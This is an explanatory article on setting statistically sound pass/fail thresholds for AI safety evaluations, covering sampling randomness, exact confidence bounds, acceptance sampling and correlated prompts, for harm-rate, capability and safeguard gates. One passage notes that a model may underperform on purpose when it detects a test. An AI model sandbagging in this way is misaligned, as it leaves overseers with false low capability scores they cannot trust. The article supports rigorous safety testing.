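# Setting pass or fail thresholds on AI safety evaluations with random results

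## What is a go or no-go safety test, and why can the same model pass and fail it?

A go or no-go safety test is an evaluation that a developer uses to decide whether to release an AI model, train it further, add safeguards or hold it back. Most of these tests concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which produce text in reply to a written request called a prompt. Testers give the model a set of prompts, count the replies that show an unwanted behaviour and compare the result with a threshold that the developer chose beforehand. The rule that turns this comparison into a decision is called a gate.

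A language model usually picks its words by a random draw, so the same model, given the same prompts, can pass a gate on one run and fail it on the next. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, evaluation pipelines still often treat models as deterministic, as if they always returned the same output for the same input.

### The parts of a gate

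In a simple gate, a developer may release a model only if fewer than 1% of its replies to a defined prompt set are harmful. The behaviour being tested is the harmful reply, which somebody has to define in writing. The prompt set might contain requests for help with fraud or weapons. The sampling setting controls how the model chooses its words. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, labels each reply harmful or acceptable. The metric is the share of replies labelled harmful, the limit is 1%, and the consequence is release or no release.

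A trial is the unit that testers count, which here is one reply. For an AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps, a trial is usually one whole attempt at a task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word this way.

The limit applies to the harm rate, which is the true probability that a trial produces the unwanted output. Testers can only estimate this rate from the share of harmful replies in a finite test, which may be higher or lower. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the harm rate depends on the model, the method of drawing out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling procedure, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

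*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions of failure, so one set of replies can yield three failure rates. The strict definition covers only harmful replies, the medium one adds every other reply that does not refuse the request, and the broad one adds gibberish as well. Default settings also change between models. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a new default for "effort", the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. A request that doesn't set effort runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 but ran at high on the earlier Claude Opus 5. A tester who reused an old script without setting the effort would be comparing the two models under different conditions.

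*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for releasing applications built on language models. The gate's safety criterion is that at least 95% of safety tests pass. This criterion doesn't depend on the number of tests, so 19 passes out of 20 and 950 out of 1,000 count the same, although the larger test gives a much more precise estimate of the true pass rate.

### How a model samples its replies

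A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, giving token *i* the probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it over the others.

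*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-service agent chooses among four actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of escalating the case, 14.2% of asking for clarification and 1.9% of denying the request. The chance of a denial drops to about 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at temperature 2. If denial were the unwanted behaviour and the limit were 1%, the model would be within the limit at temperature 0.5 and over it at temperature 1, even though the scores are the same.

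The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, and if the model, prompt, software and numerical conditions are also the same, the model gives the same reply. Fixing the seed is useful for finding bugs, but it does little for a gate, because the tester keeps seeing one sample while users of the released model get others. The draws matter even more in an agent. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a few different tokens can call a different tool, whose output then changes every later step.

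At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but replies to the same prompt can still differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits can reverse their ranking, and the replies then diverge from that token onward.

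*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software was slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described the dependence on batches as a problem for test suites that assume repeatable output.

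When a model's wording changes between runs, the verdict sometimes changes too, which can affect a gate's result. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 settings. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did. For one model, 81 prompts changed label at temperature zero, at least nine of them only because of noise in the grader. The models tested have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the percentages may not carry over to those.

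Testers cannot set the temperature to zero on many commercial models. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A developer posted an error message showing the same restriction for a GPT-5 model in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Testers of such models have to treat each reply as one draw from many possible replies.

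### What a false pass means for behaviour, capability and safeguards

A gate can make a false pass, letting through a model whose true rate is above the limit, or a false stop, blocking a model whose true rate is acceptable. Pollanen (2026) says in *The Price of Correlated Tests* that the common convention of requiring a model to pass every test guards against false passes but does not address false stops. What counts as a false pass depends on the gate's purpose.

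For a gate on harmful behaviour, such as the 1% rule, a false pass means releasing a model that produces harmful replies more often than the developer accepts.

A gate on dangerous capability tests whether a model can do something hazardous, such as help build a biological weapon, so the developer hopes the model fails the tasks. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats a model as safe to develop and deploy if, among other conditions, it scores substantially lower than both human experts and the leading models from an earlier date on tests of worrying capabilities. A false pass occurs when a model has the capability but scores low, which can happen by chance. A model that completes a dangerous task on one attempt in ten will fail a single attempt 90% of the time, but someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one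 success.

Low scores also have causes that more attempts of the same kind do not fix. Anthropic warns that when a leading model never succeeds at a task over many trials, the task is most often broken. In a capability gate, a broken task produces the same low score that the developer hopes to see. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers underestimate their models' abilities because they draw out too little of them. Kaur adds that a model may underperform on purpose when it detects a test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more broadly that current evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capability. On that view, a low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability, but treating it as proof requires an assumption.

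A gate on safeguards tests the protections around a model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs with separate classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests and decline them. Such a gate can hold up a release by itself. In *Claude Opus 4.7* (April 2026), Anthropic wrote that it was limiting access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and testing new cybersecurity safeguards on less capable models first. A false pass here means that the safeguards stopped enough of the testers' attacks to pass but would let through more than the accepted share of the attacks the gate is meant to cover. The trial may be a single prompt or a whole campaign by a red team, a group that tries to make the system misbehave. By Kaur's reasoning, a failed attack is evidence of strong safeguards only if the same attack would have succeeded more often against weak ones.

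### Why comparing the observed rate with the limit is unreliable

The most obvious way to apply the 1% rule is to run the test and see whether the observed rate exceeds 1%. Suppose that testers collect 100 independent replies and pass the model if at most one is harmful. For a model with harm rate p, the chance of passing is the chance of no harmful reply plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^100 + 100 · p · (1 − p)^99

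For a model at 2%, twice the limit, this comes to 13.3% + 27.1%, or about 40%. If testers run the whole test twice on that model, the two verdicts will disagree 48% of the time.

| True harm rate | Chance of passing with at most one harmful reply in 100 | Chance of passing with none in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| 0.5% | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| 1% (the limit) | 73.6% | 36.6% |
| 2% | 40.3% | 13.3% |
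| 3% | 19.5% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 0.6% |

A model that gives harmful replies 2% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of a false pass, and one that gives them 0.5% of the time has a 9% chance of a false stop. One harmful reply in 100 is exactly 1%, not fewer, so a cautious developer might require none. That cuts the chance of a false pass for the 2% model to 13%, but raises the chance of a false stop for the 0.5% model to 39%. With only 100 replies, moving the cut-off reduces one error by increasing the other.

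Power is the probability that a test reaches the right verdict when a stated alternative is true. With one failure allowed, the test has about 60% power to stop a model with a 2% harm rate and 96% power to stop one with a 5% harm rate. Its power to pass a model with a 0.5% harm rate is 91%. A claim that a test "has 96% power" therefore can't be interpreted without the harm rate. Small differences in harm rate can also matter in use. Over a million replies to similar prompts, a model at 1% would produce about 10,000 harmful replies and a model at 2% about 20,000.

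Comparing a new version with an old one by their observed pass rates has the same problem, because both rates are noisy. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) evaluated such a rule for systems that look up documents before answering. The rule promoted a new version if its observed pass rate was no more than three percentage points below the old version's. With 20 to 200 tests, it let through between 29% and 42% of the versions that were actually worse. A gate that estimated the probability of a real decline reduced this to between 22% and 35%. The improvement was modest because a better rule cannot make up for the limited information in a small test.

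The share of bad models among those that pass depends on these error probabilities and, as Pollanen stresses, on the proportion of bad models among those tested. If half the candidates have a true failure rate of 2% and half have 0.5%, about 31% of the models that pass with at most one failure in 100 will be over the limit. If nine candidates in ten are at 2%, the figure is about 80%.

A more careful rule accounts for the range of harm rates that are plausible given the result. Testers compute an upper confidence bound, using a method that gives a value below the true rate in no more than a chosen share of repeated tests, such as 5%. After one harmful reply in 100, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7%, because a model with that true rate would produce at most one harmful reply in only 5% of such tests. The 5% describes how often the method errs over many tests, not the probability that this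 particular model's rate is above 4.7%. A developer can then require the bound, not just the observed rate, to be below the limit. With 100 replies, no model could meet that requirement, however safe, because the bound is about 3% even when none of the replies are harmful.

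## How many samples are needed before a pass can be trusted?

If the limit is a 1% harm rate, a model must complete at least 299 independent trials without a harmful reply before a pass gives 95% confidence that its rate is below the limit. However, a model with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, fails this test about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows two harmful replies in 628 trials gives the same protection against a false pass and passes the 0.1% model about 97% of the time. These figures assume independent trials, and replies to near-identical prompts provide less information than the same number of independent replies.

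### Assuming that the model is over the limit

A statistical test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the results would be unlikely if it were true. For a gate with limit L and true harm rate p, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or over the limit (p ≥ L), and the alternative is that it is under the limit (p < L). The test is one-sided because only having fewer failures than expected at the limit counts in favour of release. The significance level, α, is the largest chance of a false pass that the developer accepts, often 5%. A model above the limit is less likely to pass than one exactly at it, so testers only need to check the error rate at p = L.

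A developer could start from the opposite assumption, that the model is within the limit, and block it only if the results prove otherwise. However, a small test can rarely prove that a model is over the limit. With 20 replies and a limit of 1%, testers would need at least two harmful replies to conclude this at the 5% significance level. A model with a harm rate of 5% gives fewer than two about 74% of the time, so it would usually pass. Under this rule, a developer who ran no test would release the model, because there would be no evidence against it.

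If the default assumption is that the model is over the limit, no model can pass on 20 replies, and too little data leads to a stop. The developer, who wants the release and controls the testing budget, then has a reason to run enough trials. This rule rests on a judgement that a false pass is worse than a false stop. It caps the false pass rate at 5% but does not cap the false stop rate, which the developer has to control by making the test large enough.

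### Clean results and the rule of three

If each trial has probability p of producing the unwanted output, it has probability 1 − p of being clean. For n independent trials these probabilities multiply, so the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^n

The test needs this chance to be at most α for a model exactly at the limit. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − L)

For L = 1% and α = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would get through 298 trials without a failure 5.004% of the time, and 299 trials 4.95% of the time. At 90% confidence the test needs 230 trials, and at 99% it needs 459. Kaur also gets 299 and notes that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for this test at a 1% limit.

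Solving the same equation for p gives the upper confidence bound after n clean trials, 1 − α^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the 95% bound is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which applies only when there are no failures. Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 20 clean trials the rule gives 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%. The rule always slightly overestimates the bound, so a gate that uses it errs on the side of caution.

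Kaur also measures a clean result by how far it should shift belief between two possible harm rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. Kaur calculates that 138 clean prompts would halve the odds in favour of the higher rate, and 458 would cut them to a tenth. The 299-trial test cuts them by a factor of about 4.5. It is good evidence against a rate of 1% or more, but much weaker evidence about whether the rate is just under that limit or far below it.

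### Allowing some failures

A gate that allows no failures stops a model after one unlucky reply. To allow up to k failures, testers use the full probability of seeing k or fewer:

P(at most k failures) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn this sum into a confidence bound. If k is the number of failures observed, the upper bound is the value of p at which the sum equals α. With k = 0 the sum reduces to (1 − p)^n, which gives the clean-result bound.

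Software computes the bound as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this formula to certify a guardrail, a model that screens inputs for attacks. Here k is the number of attacks that the guardrail misses, and n counts only the malicious examples, since harmless ones don't affect the miss rate. The method computes the bound on data kept separate from the examples used to write the guardrail's prompt.

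A gate needs the one-sided bound. Many statistics packages return a two-sided 95% interval by default, which leaves 2.5% on each side. A tester who compares the upper end of that interval with a 1% limit would need 368 clean trials instead of 299, which is stricter than the stated 5% error rate requires.

Testers can also work out the acceptance number in advance, which is the largest number of failures that keeps the bound under the limit. The table gives the smallest sample size for several acceptance numbers, using a 1% limit and 95% confidence. It also shows the chance that models with different true harm rates would pass each test.

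| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Passes at 0.1% | Passes at 0.2% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 1% | Passes at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74.1% | 55.0% | 22.3% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 473 | 91.8% | 75.6% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 628 | 97.4% | 86.7% | 39.2% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 57.3% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |

Testers have to choose a row before the test begins. If a tester plans for 299 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, the model gets two chances to pass, and the probability of wrongly passing it can exceed 5%.

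### The cost in false stops

All four tests in the table are equally likely to stop a model at the limit, but they differ widely in how often they stop good models. A model at 0.1% has a 26% chance of a false stop with 299 trials, 8% with 473 and under 3% with 628. A model at 0.5%, which is also acceptable, has a 78% chance of a false stop with 299 trials and a 43% chance even with 1,049.

An operating-characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true harm rate, and each row of the table gives five points on one. The curve starts at 100% for a model that never fails and drops towards zero as the harm rate rises. More trials make the curve steeper, bringing it closer to the vertical drop at the limit that an ideal test would have.

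These curves come from industrial acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories from the 1920s. A buyer who could not inspect every item in a shipment would check a random sample and accept the shipment if the sample contained no more than a set number of defective items. The chance of accepting a bad shipment was called the consumer's risk, which corresponds to a false pass, and the chance of rejecting a good one was the producer's risk, which corresponds to a false stop. Engineers chose a sampling plan by fixing two points on the curve, one for each risk, and a developer can do the same. The developer might require that a model with a 1% failure rate passes at most 5% of the time and a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes at least 90% of the time. The smallest test in the table that meets both conditions has 473 trials and allows one failure.

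The closer the good model's rate is to the limit, the more trials the test needs. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, give an approximate formula, which for a gate becomes

n ≈ [ (z_α · √(L(1 − L)) + z_power · √(p(1 − p))) / (L − p) ]²

Here p is the good model's rate, and the two z values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for a 5% false-pass rate and 0.842 for 80% power. By this formula, passing a model at 0.5% with 80% power takes about 2,000 trials, nearly seven times as many as the shortest test. Krishnamoorthy and Peng warn that the approximation is sometimes poor and recommend finishing with an exact search.

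They also found that power does not rise steadily with the number of trials. For the 1% gate, the acceptance number stays at zero from 299 to 472 trials, so each extra trial only adds another chance to fail. The 0.1% model's chance of passing falls from 74% at 299 trials to 62% at 472, then jumps to 92% at 473, when the test can allow one failure. A developer with a budget for 450 trials would do better to run only 299, or to increase the budget to cover 473.

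A larger test also reduces the share of passing models that are over the limit. If half the models have a rate of 2% and half have 0.5%, about 1% of those that pass the 299-trial test are over the limit, compared with 31% for the earlier test of 100 replies. If nine models in ten are at 2% and the rest at 0.5%, that share is about 9% for the 299-trial test and 80% for the earlier one.

### Why the usual error bars mislead on small tests

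Most error bars in published evaluations come from the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. For an observed failure rate r in n trials, the usual 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r) / n)

When testers observe no failures, r is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval has no width. Taken literally, this means the true failure rate is exactly zero, whether the test had one trial or a thousand. A gate that used this formula would pass a model after a single trial without a failure.

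Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how well such intervals perform on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations each with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, or 80,000 in total. They computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. This share, called coverage, should be 95% for a 95% interval.

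With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. They missed it more often on smaller tests. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also missed too often. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some of the standard intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

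Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They don't give a minimum safe size because it depends on the case. They worry that specialised benchmarks are getting smaller, often with tens to hundreds of examples per task. They cite MLE-bench, which has 75 tasks. A safety test of that size with no failures would give an upper bound of about 3.9% on the failure rate.

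Their simulation probably understates the problem for safety gates. It spreads true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one in a hundred falls below 1%, and the averages mostly describe models that fail far more often than any gate would accept. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. The coverage of the standard 95% interval climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. From 592 trials on, the interval after exactly one failure ends below 0.5% and so misses the true rate. The interval after zero failures already missed it, and at 592 trials there is about a 20% chance of seeing zero or one failure.

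If the limit is a 1% failure rate and testers compute a one-sided 95% upper bound with the standard formula, a model that fails once in 265 trials passes, because its bound is 0.997%. The exact bound for that result is about 1.8%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 26% chance of failing at most once in 265 trials, so a gate designed for a 5% false-pass rate would have a rate of about 26%.

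Small samples also cause problems for gates that compare a new version of a model with an old one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend running both versions on the same questions, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. In their simulations of such paired tests with small samples, intervals based on the central limit theorem or the bootstrap contained the true value less often than their stated level. Intervals from a Bayesian method that modelled the pairing stayed close to that level.

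### Wilson, exact and Bayesian bounds near zero

Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the standard formula with either the Wilson interval, also called the score interval, or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the spread from each candidate value of the true rate instead of from the observed rate, so it has a positive width even when there are no failures. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over possible rates and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Both methods had close to the stated coverage in the simulations, while the exact Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

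That advice concerns two-sided intervals and average performance, whereas a gate depends on one side of the interval at one particular rate. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, explain that a method can have good two-sided coverage but poor one-sided coverage, because missing too often on one side can be offset by missing too rarely on the other. They calculated one-sided coverage for samples of 30 across all true rates. Clopper–Pearson coverage never fell below 95%. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, had large drops in coverage near both ends. Brown and colleagues had recommended Jeffreys or Wilson for two-sided intervals on samples of 40 or fewer.

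For a gate with a 1% limit and no failures allowed, the table shows how many clean trials each one-sided 95% bound requires and how often a model with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass.

| Method | Clean trials needed | Actual false-pass rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 1 | 99% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 191 | 14.7% |
| Wilson | 268 | 6.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 298 | 5.0% |
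| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 299 | 5.0% |

The uniform prior always needs exactly one trial fewer than the exact method, so the two are nearly interchangeable for this purpose, though their results mean different things. After 298 clean trials, the Bayesian calculation gives a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 1%, if the prior was reasonable. A uniform prior is sceptical here because it gives the model only a 1% chance of being within the limit before testing begins. A developer who chose a more favourable prior could pass a model with far fewer trials, so an outside reader would need to know the prior to judge the result.

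The Wilson test needs 31 fewer trials than the exact test, but only because its error rate is higher. Krishnamoorthy and Peng compared one-sided versions of the two tests and found that the Wilson test had more power only when it exceeded its stated error rate. Otherwise, the two tests had the same error rate and power. At 299 trials, for instance, both tests require a result with no failures. With 268 to 298 trials, only the Wilson test passes such a result.

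The drawback of the exact method is that it needs more trials. Its error rate is often well below 5%, because failures come in whole numbers and few combinations of trials and failures give a rate close to 5%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives general formulas for the extra sample size. For the clean 1% gate, the exact method needs the 31 extra trials shown in the table, about a tenth of the total. That seems a small addition for keeping the error rate at or below 5% at every possible harm rate. Developers can reduce the waste by choosing test sizes, such as 299 or 473, at which the actual error rate is just under 5%.

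### A third verdict for inconclusive tests

A gate with only two verdicts treats a model that the test has shown to be over the limit in the same way as a model about which the test has shown very little. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a third verdict. The framework tests AI agents by running each task many times, and it works with the share of acceptable runs, so its threshold is a minimum pass rate. It computes a two-sided 95% Wilson interval and compares it with the threshold:

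- **Pass:** the whole interval is at or above the threshold.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is below the threshold.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold.

In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. With 50 runs, the interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive with 100 runs. With 200 runs, the lower end rises just above 85%, so the agent passes.

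An inconclusive verdict helps distinguish one or two failures, which are a reason to test further, from seven, which are a reason to change the model. In the 299-trial test with a 1% limit and exact bounds at 95% on each side, no failures means a pass, one to six are inconclusive, and seven or more mean a fail. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time and otherwise gets an inconclusive result, almost never a fail. A model with a true rate of 2% gets an inconclusive result about 61% of the time and fails about 39% of the time.

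To fail a model, testers need a lower bound on its rate of harmful outputs that is above the limit, which is hard to get when harm is rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to harmful outputs and names this difficulty as one of the method's main limitations. In an experiment with two temperature settings, the samples at one setting contained no harmful outputs, so the lower bound was zero, while the samples at the other contained four.

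Bhardwaj states that an agent whose true pass rate is below the threshold will pass with probability at most α. The main text derives this guarantee from the coverage of the Wilson interval, which is only approximate. The full proof in the appendix uses the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, with a note that Wilson coverage is similar. The guarantee is false for the Wilson rule. Suppose the threshold is 50%, α is 5% and an agent succeeds in four runs out of four. The Wilson interval starts at 51%, so the agent passes. But an agent with a true pass rate just under 50% succeeds in all four runs almost 6.25% of the time, which is more than the 5% the guarantee allows.

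The flaw is harmless at a strict safety threshold. With a required pass rate of 99%, or a 1% failure limit, the two-sided Wilson rule needs 381 clean runs. An agent exactly at the threshold would pass only 2.2% of the time, below the promised 5%. The rule is cautious here because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each side, and because the Wilson error near a 99% pass rate is in the safe direction at this size. A developer who switched to a one-sided Wilson bound to save trials would lose that margin and get the 6.8% false-pass rate from the table. Replacing Wilson with Clopper–Pearson would make the theorem true at every threshold. It would also change the verdict in Bhardwaj's example, since the Clopper–Pearson interval for 180 successes in 200 runs starts just under 85%.

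The number of runs is a harder problem. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 299 runs would cost about $1,500 to $4,500 and 628 runs about $3,100 to $9,400, for one test. To contain costs, *AgentAssay* recommends at most 30 runs per scenario in routine software releases, with a rule for stopping early, and describes this as enough to detect a drop of 15 percentage points. But by its own formula for a test of fixed size, detecting a fall from 90% to 75% with 90% power takes 106 runs of each version.

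An agent cannot pass a 99% threshold with 30 runs, because even if every run succeeds, the Wilson interval starts at about 89%. Zero or one failure in 30 gives an inconclusive verdict, and two or more give a fail. Most release decisions then depend on how inconclusive results are handled. *AgentAssay* sends them to manual review and does not block the release automatically, on the grounds that teams may accept such results with human oversight. If the reviewers usually approve, the process goes back to releasing models unless a test proves them unsafe, and the 5% false-pass rate applies only to the few releases that passed the test. A safety gate can keep its error rate by blocking release after an inconclusive result until a larger test, planned in advance, produces a pass.

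## How do variations between prompts, seeds and settings change the sample size?

Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so testers learn less from ten replies to one prompt than from one reply to each of ten prompts. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, a test with 500 prompts and ten replies to each gives about as much information as 909 independent trials, and more replies to the same prompts cannot raise that figure above 1,000. For a 1% limit and no failures allowed, testers need 299 different prompts to keep the false-pass rate at 5%. They can use fewer only if they assume something about how harm is spread across prompts.

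### Variation between prompts and between replies

Much current practice rests on formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out for language model tests. Miller treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. The score on prompt *i* is

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average score the model would get over endless replies to that prompt, and ε_i is the luck of one particular reply. In a test for harmful replies, x_i is the prompt's own probability of drawing one. If testers collect one reply to each of n prompts, the variance of the average score is

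[Var(x) + E(σ_i²)] / n

Here Var(x) measures how much prompts differ from one another, and E(σ_i²) is the average variance between replies to a single prompt. If testers instead collect K replies per prompt and average them, the formula becomes

[Var(x) + E(σ_i²) / K] / n

Extra replies reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. Miller gives an example in which the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the variance between replies is 1/6. Two replies per question cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds.

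The balance between the two terms differs from test to test, even when the average score is the same. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work by the US standards institute, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. Questions about logical validity varied less in difficulty, but the models were less consistent on repeated attempts, so repeating questions would help more with this set.

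Replies to open-ended tasks also vary. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) analysed 12,000 replies to requests for new uses for plastic bottles. Differences between one model's replies to the same prompt made up 10.56% to 33.70% of the total variance. Some of this may have come from server load or software changes, which the study could not separate from sampling.

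### The design effect and the effective sample size

The same split can be written as a correlation. For a yes-or-no outcome such as harmful or acceptable, the correlation ρ between two replies to the same prompt is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

ρ = Var(x) / [Var(x) + E(σ_i²)]

In Miller's example, ρ is 1/3. If each prompt gets m replies, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for the same number of independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

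1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect. For 500 prompts with ten replies each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is 5,000 / 5.5, or about 909. With more replies per prompt, it approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ, which here is 1,000.

| Replies to each of 500 prompts | Total replies | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective size, ρ = 0.5 | Effective size, ρ = 0.9 |
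|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 750 | 536 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2,632 | 909 | 549 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 4,587 | 990 | 555 |
| No limit | – | 5,000 | 1,000 | 556 |

A correlation of about 0.5 can easily arise when harm is rare. If 2% of prompts draw a harmful reply half the time and the other 98% never do, the harm rate is 1% and the correlation ρ is 0.49.

Ignoring this correlation can make a gate's false-pass rate much higher than intended. Testers who know that a 1% limit requires 299 clean trials might send 30 prompts ten times each and pass the model if all 300 replies are clean. They would believe that their false-pass rate was 5%, but with harm concentrated as in this example, a model exactly at the limit would pass about 55% of the time, because 30 prompts often include none of the bad ones.

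The effective sample size is an approximation. In this example it is 55, and a model at the limit would get through 55 independent trials without a failure about 58% of the time, close to the true chance of 55%. But if the harm rates across prompts followed a beta distribution with the same average and the same ρ, the chance of a clean result would be 41%. Kaur therefore advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for a confidence bound, and instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from prompt to prompt.

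Testers cannot estimate ρ from a run with no failures, but they can avoid the problem by using the number of prompts as the sample size. The chance that all m replies to a prompt are clean is never greater than the chance that one reply is clean. So if testers draw 299 prompts independently from the population they care about, a model at the 1% limit gives a clean result at most 5% of the time, whatever ρ is and however many replies each prompt gets. Fewer than 299 prompts cannot guarantee this, because 1% of prompts might always draw harmful replies while the rest never do.

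The same method works when the test allows failures. Testers count a prompt as failed if any of its replies is harmful, then compute the exact bound from the number of failed prompts. The bound also holds for the share of replies that are harmful, because that share cannot exceed the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply.

Sampling more replies per prompt makes the test more likely to fail an acceptably safe model. If the test uses 299 prompts and allows no harmful replies, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing with one reply per prompt. With five replies per prompt, that chance could be as low as 22% if the model's failures are spread evenly across prompts.

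### When the prompts themselves are related

Prompts can also resemble one another. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, ask several questions about one text or translate one question into several languages. Miller handles these groups with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The standard error measures the typical distance between a test's average and the true average, and the clustered version is

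√[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_{i,c} is the score on question *i* in group *c*, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum runs over pairs of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the error when both scores are above average or both are below it. If scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

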